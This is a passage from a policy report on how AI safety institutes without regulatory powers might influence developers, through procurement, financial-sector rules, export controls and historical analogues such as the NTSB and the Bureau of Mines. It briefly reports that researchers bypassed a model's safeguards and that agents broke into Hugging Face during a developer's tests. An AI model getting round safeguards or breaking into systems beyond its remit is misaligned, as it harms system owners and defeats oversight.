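| United Kingdom, as the Commons committee reportedly proposes | AISI | A separate regulator | Government rejects compulsory testing |
| United States, as Hassabis proposes | Industry-funded standards body | The same body, under federal supervision | Proposal |

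### One body or two

Developers have given AISI help that might be hard to specify in a law, such as early prototypes of safeguards and frequent meetings with their engineers. They would probably volunteer less if the same officials could fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body outside any ministry and opposes turning it into a regulator.

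American aviation offers some evidence for separation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were wary of an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing the lessons. Anonymity would be much harder in AI. Thousands of pilots file reports, but only a handful of companies build leading models, so a regulator told of a fault in one could easily guess which company had built it.

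A single body that both tests and enforces has its own advantages. Its enforcers can ask its testers what a result means, findings don't get lost between two offices, and it needs fewer experts. With a legal power of access, it would also depend less on goodwill, which did not protect AISI's access when the White House intervened in September.

If the institute and the regulator are separate bodies, the hardest decision is when the institute must tell the regulator about a fault. If it reports every fault, developers will treat it as part of the regulator, but withholding them all may lead the regulator to approve a model that government testers know to be dangerous. A workable rule might let the institute keep ordinary faults private while the developer repairs them, but require it to report any fault that could contribute to a catastrophe and remains unrepaired after a fixed period. Developers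 would know the rule before they shared anything, and those that intended to fix serious faults would lose little by it.

Two bodies with such a rule seem the better choice for Britain. AISI has enough specialists to lend some to a regulator, and its relationships with developers would take a long time to rebuild. The arrangement would work only if the regulator had its own power of access, since developers could otherwise avoid scrutiny by ending their cooperation with AISI.

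### Expertise in smaller states

Few smaller countries could staff two bodies, so Kenya or Singapore could keep one technical team and lend its members to existing regulators for particular cases. The regulators would still decide on any penalty. Such a team would mainly need to understand other institutes' tests well enough to use them. Burnham has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, and visiting researchers could learn more from helping with a real evaluation than from reading its results.

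Preparation can also be cheap. India's "Safe & Trusted AI" programme costs about ₹4.1 crore a year. With a 40% chance of a law and a head start of only one year, four years of that spending would break even if a year of regulation were worth about ₹41 crore, or a little over $4 million. But the programme's published projects mostly concern bias, privacy and auditing, so they would prepare India better for rules on lending or hiring than for rules on frontier models.

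India's plan to spread the work among universities and companies has mixed effects on staffing. Professors with permanent posts are less likely to leave than young civil servants on short contracts, but they do not work for the state, so a regulator could not simply order them to investigate an incident. Before the government completes its delayed consultation on AI regulation, the institute could sign agreements with some of them on security clearance, conflicts of interest and how soon they would be available in an emergency. These agreements would be useful whichever rules the government chose.

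## Using domestic buyers to influence foreign developers

India's government cannot order an American AI company to fix a model, but it regulates the Indian banks, hospitals and telecom companies that might buy the model, and it buys AI for its own ministries. If these buyers refused any model that failed a certain test, the developer would have to improve the model or lose those sales. An institute needs no legal powers to write that test, because the buyers and their regulators put the pressure on the developer.

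This route works only if the buyers' business is worth enough for the developer to care, the government holds firm if the developer refuses, and the test covers dangers large enough to matter. The developer must also improve the model for everyone, not just for one customer. This route would be most useful to countries that depend on foreign models. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 AI models on sale worldwide, two of them built by Indian companies, and reported that American and Chinese models do almost all of India's AI work.

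### Procurement, duties and advice

In public procurement, the state is the buyer, so a ministry can require a test in its contracts without any new law. A developer that refuses the test loses the contract but can still sell to everyone else in the country.

Duties on regulated deployers affect more of the market. A banking regulator can tell every bank what to check before it uses a model. The duty does not bind the developer, but banks must get the evidence for those checks from the developer or limit their use of the model.

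Voluntary guidance only advises buyers on what to ask for. In March 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a toolkit for managing AI risk developed with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Such guidance can spread good tests cheaply, and a regulator can later make parts of it mandatory, but until then a developer loses nothing if its customers ignore the advice.

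Procurement rules and legal duties can both make buyers ask about harms they would otherwise overlook, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. But the developer might then add safeguards only to the version it sells to one bank or ministry, and an attacker would use another version. To reduce catastrophic risk, the buyer's conditions have to cover the version on general sale, which is much more than customers usually demand.

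### When a developer would comply

A developer that cares only about profit will meet a state's requirement if:

**m + s > k**

- m is the profit it would lose in that market by refusing.
- s is the value of reusing the same evidence elsewhere.
- k is the cost of complying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs $30 million and business from one state yields a profit of $8 million over the same period. The developer will refuse unless the evidence is worth more than $22 million to it elsewhere. But if five similar states accept the same evidence and together yield $40 million, the developer is $10 million better off complying.

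The five states don't have to sign a joint contract, as long as they require the same test. If each state after the first adds its own requirements, the pool fails once each addition costs more than $2.5 million, because the four additions would then exceed the $10 million to spare. An extra set of questions in Tamil or Swahili would probably cost less than that, but a separate audit of the company might cost more.

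The pool can also break up. Four states would yield $32 million, which is still just enough, but three would yield only $24 million. A developer could defeat the demand by persuading two members to drop it, perhaps with a discount or a promise to build a data centre. Each member also has a reason to leave, since it would get the improved model anyway if the others stayed.

The developer must also believe the threat. With all five states in the pool, it will comply only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that they would stop buying, since 75% of $40 million is $30 million. Whether it believes them depends on what the buyers would lose by stopping. The threat is believable if hospitals can switch to a similar model within a week, but not if they have built their record systems around one product.

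Reuse can even leave a developer worse off, because satisfying one state may annoy the US government, which opposes burdensome foreign rules, or encourage ten other states to make demands. But a developer that has already prepared evidence for the European Union can send it to Kenya with almost no extra work, so a small state will find it easiest to get evidence that a larger one has already required.

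Developers will also look for the cheapest way to comply. If the rule accepts a $1 million report in place of a $30 million improvement to the model, one state's $8 million is enough to make a developer produce the report, but the developer will leave the model unchanged.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and all AI technologies, and MAS expects firms to manage the risks of AI from other companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Ignoring a MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risks.

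ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms, had asked MAS for a narrower rule that concentrated on AI a firm buys directly and not on AI its suppliers use in their own work. It argued that so many suppliers now use AI that firms could not sensibly apply the full guidelines to all of them. MAS does not seem to have accepted this. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI in delivered services, including AI that third parties develop or operate.

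Developers would mostly receive requests for documents. In *Singapore authorities consider stepping up AI risk oversight in the financial industry*, the consultancy Verdantix expected banks to ask their vendors for evidence of suitable AI controls. The main expectations in Singapore's plans do not include passing a test by the country's AI Safety Institute, and firms may tailor their approach to their own risks.

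It is too early for the guidelines to have changed a model. The oversight requirements begin in October 2027 and those on AI life-cycle controls a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The safety institute still has time to contribute. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The institute has already led international tests of whether agents commit fraud or leak data, which a bank would want to know.

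### The Reserve Bank of India's draft

In December 2024, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), set up a committee on responsible AI in finance, according to its *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*. On 24 June 2026, the bank released draft guidance on the models that banks and other lenders use and invited comments until 24 July, according to The Star's *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026).

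The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) would hold lenders accountable for a model's results even if another company built it. Lenders would have to validate the model themselves, even if the vendor provides a certificate, and test how it behaves when someone tries to manipulate it. ThePrint reported that lenders would also need a "kill switch" to shut down a faulty AI system at once.

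Under the provision most useful to a safety institute, lenders' contracts should give them enough technical documentation to validate the model, and should give audit rights to both the lenders and their supervisor. The supervisor may use outside experts, so the central bank could name India's safety institute as its expert. The institute would then examine a foreign developer's model under a bank's contract, even though it has no power of access of its own.

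A developer could refuse to sign such a contract. Under the draft, if a vendor discloses too little, the lender should reduce the risk in some other way, for example by limiting what it uses the model for. This is sensible for the lender, but a secretive developer may then lose only part of its Indian banking business, which would make m in the formula smaller than the whole market.

The draft could also create demand for an institute's tests, because it would make hundreds of lenders validate the same few models. Suppose 200 lenders each spend $50,000 validating the same model, or $10 million in total. If the institute could halve each lender's bill by doing the common part of the work for $1 million, the lenders would save $5 million. This would work only if the central bank accepted the shared results, because the draft makes each lender responsible for its own validation.

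Most of these checks concern wrong answers, bias and unexplained decisions. The central bank could add a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but that would stretch its mandate to protect customers and the financial system. Such a test would fit more naturally in public procurement.

### Government purchasing

Foreign suppliers that find a condition too costly may stay out of the market until the government relaxes it, as happened with cloud computing in South Korea. For years, a company selling cloud services to public bodies there needed a security certificate that in practice required physically separate equipment, and the big American providers did not enter that market. In 2023 the government created a lower tier that allowed separation by software, and in December 2024 Microsoft became the first foreign company to qualify. However, the condition concerned data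 security, not the behaviour of AI models.

Other governments have asked for less. Japan adopted guidelines in May 2025 that give ministries checklists for buying generative AI. Britain's Cabinet Office advised departments in 2024 that they could ask bidders to disclose their use of AI, but answers to its sample questions did not affect a bid's score.

| Place | Rule | Does it require a safety institute's test? | Effect on developers so far |
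|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Guidelines for financial firms, October 2026 | No | None known, as the first phase starts in October 2027 |
| India | Draft guidance for lenders, June 2026 | No, lenders validate models themselves | None known |
| South Korea | Security certificate for cloud services | No | Foreign firms qualified after the government relaxed the rule |
| Japan | Checklists for ministries, May 2025 | No | Paperwork |
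| United Kingdom | Optional questions for bidders, 2024 | No | Paperwork |

There is no public evidence that any developer has changed a frontier model to satisfy one of these rules. The best-known case of a single country changing an AI product involved a legal order, not a purchase. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. These changes did not affect what the model could do or would refuse to do.

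Nobody has yet tried the full mechanism, in which an institute writes a test for dangerous abilities and a government refuses to buy models that fail it. The condition for compliance suggests that one mid-sized state probably couldn't get foreign developers to comply if the test required expensive changes.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

Dependence on foreign models also gives the seller's government power over the buyers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later the US commerce secretary told the company it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its foreign employees, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

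Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

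The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter anyway. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A developer can evidently change a safeguard within three weeks when it stands to lose every customer for its best models, but no purchasing rule in India or Singapore could threaten so large a loss.

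The US government's legal authority was uncertain. Rasser, citing an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Rasser proposes a security review agency with a clear legal basis and a path towards recognising allies' reviews. Under that system, a foreign institute with a good reputation might help keep models available in its own country.

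Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. In India, Lalitagauri Kulkarni had already argued in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) that the country needs institutions that can assess such models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. The brokerage Bernstein had also warned that export controls could leave India's software industry behind its competitors, according to China Money Network's *China's Low-Cost AI Push Challenges India's Dependence on Foreign Models* (2026).

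Even wealthy buyers have this dependence. In 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of an arrangement with the US government that accompanied a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. G42 accepted conditions from the seller's government and did not set its own.

Buyers can reduce the danger by preparing to switch. In a draft published while Fable 5 was unavailable, the Reserve Bank of India asks lenders to plan for the loss of a model and to consider how much they depend on a few providers. The bank must have started writing it before the American order. Such plans protect lenders if a foreign government cuts off a model, and make it more believable that lenders would drop a developer that failed a safety test.

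### India's request for Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest cyber models so they can find and repair flaws in important software. Its first partners, in April 2026, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. On 3 July, S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry said India wanted access so it could "stress-test our systems", according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

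Krishnan said India was negotiating with "American counterparts", which suggests that officials in Washington mattered at least as much as Anthropic. Two weeks later, Constantin reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed US government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disagreed. If they were right, the US government could keep the model from India even if India offered Anthropic a large contract and agreed with it on every condition.

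India had begun testing without waiting for an answer. Krishnan estimated that existing models could do 60–70% of the planned work. The rest may be the most important part, because the strongest models are likely to find flaws that the others miss. But open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so India could probably do much of the remaining testing within a year, though attackers would gain the same ability at the same time.

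India would find it hard to make demands of Anthropic, because a government asking for early access to a company's best model is in a weak position to threaten to stop buying from it. India might do better to offer something in return. For example, its institute could test Anthropic's safeguards in Indian languages and share the results for free, which would help the company's engineers.

### Open-weight models have no vendor

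Many Indian companies have already found an alternative to American models. Puneet Kumar, who runs the Indian venture arm of the investment company Mirae Asset, said several consumer startups he had met since mid-2025 used Chinese open-weight models because these cut costs to about a tenth, according to Guancha's *印度要搞自主AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Nikkei Asia. Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's models in southern India for $0.51 to $5.40 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models cost $30 to $54.

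Bordoloi (2026) noted in November, in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, that even Sarvam AI, one of India's leading developers, now offers Chinese models. India has also unveiled its own family of models. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in China's state-run Global Times, calls the family "Chariot-1". If ministries find the Indian models good enough, they will depend less on both countries.

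Cheap alternatives make it more believable that Indian buyers would leave OpenAI or Anthropic. They also reduce what those companies have to lose, because a startup that already uses DeepSeek cannot take its business away from OpenAI. India probably has less bargaining power than one would expect from its huge number of users, since a market this sensitive to price may yield little profit.

The alternatives also weaken the state's control over safety. When an Indian company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer earns nothing from that use (m is zero), and there is no contract in which to demand a test. The state can still place duties on the company, or on a host such as Microsoft, which could add filters and keep records of misuse, but neither duty would affect a criminal with a private copy.

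An institute can at least help buyers choose between open models. Pranay Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy, of the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, have urged India to get better at adapting and testing Chinese models while these remain available. An institute with those skills could make the state's computers safer by telling ministries which version to install and which safeguards to add. It could also warn about what attackers can now do, which may help more against catastrophic misuse.

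### Dangers before any sale

Foreign buyers cannot put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy a model that it does not offer them. Some of the worst dangers arise before a model goes on sale, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A developer can also use its most capable model privately for months or, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, offer it only to approved American organisations.

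A government could place conditions on the company as well as on its product. Public buyers already ask clothing suppliers about working conditions in their factories. They could similarly ask an AI supplier to report serious accidents during internal testing, or to let an outside reviewer such as METR inspect its internal safeguards. Developers would probably resist an inspection, because their internal research is what they most want to hide from rivals.

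Accident reports are a more realistic demand. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, so a supplier could send copies to an Indian or Kenyan ministry at little cost. In the invented example, one state's $8 million would easily cover that cost. The developer would mainly worry about leaks, so an institute with security-cleared staff could receive the reports for the ministry.

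## Earlier technical agencies without regulatory powers

American accident investigators have worked for decades with the kind of report that an Indian or Kenyan ministry might ask an AI supplier to share, but they cannot write safety rules or fine companies. Several other technical bodies that tried to make cars, computer systems and coal mines safer also lacked these powers. Their records give some idea of which missing power matters most.

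### The transport accident board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, investigates every civil aircraft accident in the country and many accidents on railways, roads and waterways. It cannot ground an aircraft or order an airline to change anything, but its investigators have a legal right to enter accident sites, test wreckage, and demand records and testimony.

Most of the board's aviation recommendations go to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the transportation department. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the transportation secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing and must give reasons for refusing any part of it. The board must publish both the recommendation and the response.

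Recipients accept about four in five of the NTSB's recommendations, by the board's own count. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008, but these vary so little that they are probably cumulative. In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

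Those figures exclude recommendations that are still open. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025 the board had closed 80 as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable, had reconsidered or dropped nine, and still had 69 open. The success rate was therefore 73% among those closed as acceptable or unacceptable, but 43% among all 187. The closed recommendations had taken an average of 1,381 days, or almost four years. The board also grades the responses itself and may avoid making recommendations that nobody will follow, so a high rate is better evidence of cooperation than of lives saved.

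Cheap or urgent changes can happen fast. In 2018 the board asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release, and the FAA did so three days later. But the board has also repeatedly asked for charter and commuter operators to monitor their flight data, and Roggow lists that request as still open, with an unacceptable response.

The longest refusals to act on the board's recommendations tend to end after a disaster. The board has called since 2008 for aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby traffic, and it repeated the call after a 2019 collision in Alaska (Eno Center for Transportation, *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*). The FAA did not require it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. ADS-B In might not have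 shown the helicopter to the airliner's pilots, because the helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but it could have shown the airliner to the helicopter's crew. In November 2026 the House and Senate agreed in principle to require ADS-B In in crowded airspace (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*), but they had not settled the terms for military aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

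While Congress was negotiating, the NTSB publicly objected that one House bill "fails to implement our recommendation". It could do so because it is an independent board. AISI is part of the British government and would find it much harder to criticise a government bill.

Governments could easily give AI institutes the power to require replies to their recommendations. The requirement would bind ministries rather than companies, so a country with no influence over frontier developers could still adopt it. India, for example, could require its IT ministry and central bank to answer the safety institute's recommendations in public within 90 days.

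### The chemical accident board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) follows the same design. It has about 40 staff and does not issue rules or fines. After an accident, it can enter the plant, demand documents and question witnesses. Federal regulators have 180 days to answer its recommendations. Since 2020, companies have had to report serious accidental releases to the board within eight hours. Congress provided for this requirement in 1990, but the board introduced it only after a court ordered it to.

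According to the running count on CSB's *News Release Sign Up* page, the board has closed 927 of its 1,047 recommendations (89%). The board also closes recommendations that recipients have rejected, so this is not an adoption rate.

As in aviation, requests that cost little to carry out succeed more easily. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* records that a molasses company satisfied the board by adding the temperature at which a sugar product decomposes to its safety data sheets. The board had much less success when, in 2006, it asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, for a national rule on combustible dust. Two years later a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 and abandoned it in 2017.

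A small board is also easy to weaken. Congress created the CSB in 1990 but did not fund it until 1998. The Trump administration moved to abolish it before a chemical tank failure killed 11 people in Washington state in 2026 (Ludwig, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, 2026). Congress instead gave it $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Safety+Health, *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’*). But from July 2025 until at least May 2026, it had only two of its five board members (AIHA, *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB*, 2026).

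### Crash tests that need no consent

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has no legal powers. It cannot force a carmaker to supply a car, answer a question or change a design. But it can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish a star rating without the maker's cooperation.

Carmakers attacked the programme when it published its first results in February 1997, arguing that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting adults. The Volvo S40 earned four stars that July. The Rover 100, a small car whose basic design dated from 1980, had received one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars. Carmakers now advertise their ratings and often pay for tests of their own models.

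In a 2002 study of collisions between cars in Sweden, road safety researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall reported that models with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, measured by severe and fatal injuries. This is reasonable evidence that the test measures real protection, which no one has shown for restaurant hygiene grades. The study does not show how much the ratings themselves improved car safety. European law made front and side crash tests compulsory for new models from October 1998, so makers already had to meet a minimum, which the ratings encouraged them to exceed.

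Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although its design had changed little.

Global NCAP, a British charity, used the same method in India. In January 2014 it published crash tests of five popular small cars sold there. It tested basic versions without airbags, and all five got zero stars. Volkswagen then made two airbags standard on the Indian Polo. India introduced compulsory crash tests for new models in 2017 and its own rating programme in 2023.

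A small AI institute can buy access to a public model as easily as Euro NCAP can buy a car. But Euro NCAP has influence because drivers worry about their own safety, and few buyers of an AI model worry that it will help a stranger make a weapon.

### NIST's voluntary and binding standards

NIST, the standards agency that houses the American AI institute, cannot order private companies to do anything. Its Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, lists practices for managing the risk of cyberattacks and is voluntary for companies. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using it by 2015. There is much less evidence on whether those organisations suffered fewer attacks.

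NIST's security standards have more force inside government. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made them binding on federal agencies, except for national security systems, and ended the agencies' right to waive them. NIST drafts the standards, the commerce secretary issues them, and the White House budget office checks whether agencies comply. A presidential order in 2017 also required agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, which is optional for businesses such as banks.

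These rules also affect private suppliers. A company that wants to sell encryption products to federal agencies generally needs an accredited laboratory to test them against a NIST standard. Few companies would build a separate, weaker product for other customers. Congress could do the same for AI by making the institute's tests a condition of federal purchases. This would work better in the United States than in India or Kenya, because the American government is a far larger customer.

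NIST has also judged security without waiting for a disaster. In 1997 it invited cryptographers to propose a new encryption standard, and 15 teams from around the world submitted designs. NIST published the designs, so rival experts could spend a little over two years trying to break them before it chose a Belgian one in 2000. That design is now the world's most widely used encryption standard. Publication was a condition of entry, so NIST did not need a right of access.

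An agency without regulatory powers depends heavily on its reputation. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. The American AI institute now does some of its testing in classified settings, so foreign governments have reason to be wary of similar interference.

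### The Bureau of Mines before 1941

Coal mining killed 3,242 Americans in 1907, the worst year on record. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines. The Bureau could investigate and do research, but it could not set safety rules or inspect a mine without the owner's permission. Regulation stayed with the states. In 1910, American coal mines had 3.91 deaths for every 1,000 miners, compared with 1.70 in England and 1.98 in Prussia, according to the CDC's history of the Bureau. British government inspectors had been inspecting mines underground since 1850.

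The Bureau was good at finding out why miners died. It built an experimental mine near Pittsburgh and in October 1911 set off an explosion there that helped prove coal dust could explode without methane. About 15,000 people, including President Taft, attended the safety demonstration in the city that week. The Bureau trained more than 50,000 miners in first aid, rescue and firefighting in its first year, and in 1912 it ran over 10,000 tests on explosives to find those least likely to ignite gas. Manufacturers made safer lamps and electrical equipment as a result of its work, and several states tightened their laws.

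Mine owners were slower to act. By 1922 the Bureau had verified that spreading powdered rock over coal dust could help prevent explosions. In 1930 only 8.4% of underground soft-coal mines did this, and in 1940 only 9.1%. But these mines were large, and their share of output rose from a third to more than half over the decade. Safer explosives also spread gradually. They first made up more than half of all explosives used in coal mines in about 1929 or 1940, depending on which of the CDC's figures is right.

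Like the large mines, today's leading AI developers have the money and staff to act on advice. A voluntary system can therefore seem successful to anyone who looks only at the biggest companies, while most of the others do nothing.

The Bureau also kept many of its findings secret. In 1932 its staff wrote 204 confidential reports on inspections of mines and other workplaces. It gave 84 of them to the operators and published none. The next year, budget cuts reduced its staff by about a third and stopped its research on roof falls, which had long killed more miners than explosions did.

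Even so, the death rate in American coal mining fell by about 42% between 1906–1910 and 1936–1940. Some of this decline came from state laws and better equipment, and the Bureau contributed to both. But more than 59,000 coal miners died from 1911 to 1940, and the American death rate did not fall below England's 1910 rate until 1949.

### Entry, orders and fines

After a series of explosions in 1940, Congress passed a law in 1941 giving federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines. The law set no safety standards, according to *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, a summary by today's regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Inspectors could only make recommendations. In the first four and a half years, owners made some 200,000 of the recommended improvements, which is substantial for unenforceable advice but only about 35% of what inspectors recommended.

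Other people could now use what the inspectors knew. *IC 8133 Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* (Westfield, 1962) describes how the Bureau consulted management and labour and then issued a safety code in 1946. The government had seized the soft-coal mines that year during a strike, and its agreement with the miners' union provided for the code. The union had safety committees in the mines, and in 1948 the Bureau began training their members. Congress turned the code into federal standards in 1947, but it provided no means of enforcing them, and they expired after a year.

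In December 1951 an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in Illinois killed 119 miners. The mine had used rock dust, but probably not well enough. According to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, an account of the law that followed, disasters had continued even though the Bureau had told the industry long before what caused explosions and how to prevent them.

The 1952 law required rock dusting in the mines it covered and annual inspections in some of them. Inspectors could order miners out of a mine that was in imminent danger. An owner could be fined for defying such an order or refusing entry, but not for breaking a safety standard alone. Mines with fewer than 15 workers were exempt. In the first year, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time, and 1,200 stopped using open-flame lights. Thirty years of research and persuasion had not changed practices in so many mines so quickly.

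An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968. The next year, Congress passed a law that required four inspections a year in every underground coal mine, fines for all violations, and criminal penalties for deliberate ones (MSHA's *1969 federal coal mine health and safety act passed*).

The death rates in this table come from the yearly totals in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, averaged over five-year periods.

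| Years | Federal powers over coal mines | Deaths a year per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1910 | None | 3.90 |
| 1936–1940 | Research, and entry with permission | 2.27 |
| 1942–1946 | Right of entry | 2.64 |
| 1947–1951 | Right of entry, and briefly standards without enforcement | 1.73 |
| 1953–1957 | Orders to leave dangerous mines | 1.56 |
| 1965–1969 | The same, extended to small mines in 1966 | 1.75 |
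| 1970–1974 | Frequent inspections and fines | 1.10 |
| 1976–1980 | The same, strengthened in 1977 | 0.54 |

### What else changed in the mines

The death rate rose after inspectors gained the right to enter mines in 1941, probably because of the war. Mines worked many more days a year than they had during the Depression, so each miner spent longer in danger. But there were still far fewer deaths per million tons of coal in 1942–1945 (2.04) than in 1916–1918 (3.91).

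The fall after the war is just as hard to interpret. It coincided with the Bureau's code and the union's safety committees, but strikes in 1949 and 1950 also kept miners out of the pits. From 1947 the Bureau promoted roof bolts, long steel rods that hold together the rock above a tunnel, and by 1957 mines that used them produced more than half of the soft coal mined underground. Machines were also replacing men at the coal face.

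A miner's risk of dying was slightly higher in 1969 than in 1952. Total deaths fell by 63% over that period, but the number of miners fell by 67%, so the drop in deaths does not show that the 1952 law worked. The law was mainly meant to prevent major disasters, whereas many miners died one or two at a time under falling rock.

The evidence of lives saved is strongest for the 1969 law, because the death rate had hardly moved for almost two decades and then fell by more than two-thirds in a single decade. Part of the fall occurred because surface mining, which is safer, was growing and because the figures include office workers from 1973. But the rate was already down to 0.96 in 1972, before the count changed.

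Statistical work broadly supports this reading, though it suggests the right of entry was more effective. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), the political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford studied coal-mining deaths from 1932 to 1976 and concluded that the laws of 1941 and 1969 had lowered the death rate but the 1952 law had not.

Some of the improvement in coal mine safety would probably have come without any federal powers, because metal mines also seem to have become safer without them. Federal officials had no right to enter metal mines until 1961, and then only to collect information for a study. Metal mines had more than 3 deaths per 1,000 workers in 1910, while MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* implies a rate of only about 0.6 per 1,000 for 1959–1962. The later rate also covers quarries, mills, and sand and gravel pits, so the two groups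 are not the same.

In 1973 the interior secretary moved all enforcement from the Bureau to a separate agency, because the Bureau was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources and the two tasks could appear to conflict. The American AI institute has a similar mix of duties, since it both tests models for dangers and defends American companies against foreign regulation.

### How AI institutes compare

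The entries for AI institutes in this table concern catastrophic harms, not everyday ones such as fraud.

| Body | Evidence by right | Products it can buy and test | Frequent, visible accidents | A regulator behind it | Firms under home jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| CSB | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Euro NCAP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
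| NIST, security standards | No | Partly | Partly | For federal agencies | Yes |
| Bureau of Mines, 1910–1941 | No | No | Yes | Some states | Yes |
| Bureau of Mines, 1941–1952 | Yes | No | Yes | Some states | Yes |
| US AI institute | No | After release | No | Some states | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | After release | No | Not for frontier AI | Mostly not |
| South Korea's AI institute | No | After release | No | Science ministry | Domestic firms only |
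| Institutes in India and Singapore | No | After release | No | For deployers | Mostly not |

The American AI institute most resembles the Bureau of Mines before 1941. It does good research but needs permission to see the most important evidence, while a few states have begun to regulate. The British institute also needs permission and has less influence over the companies, most of which are foreign.

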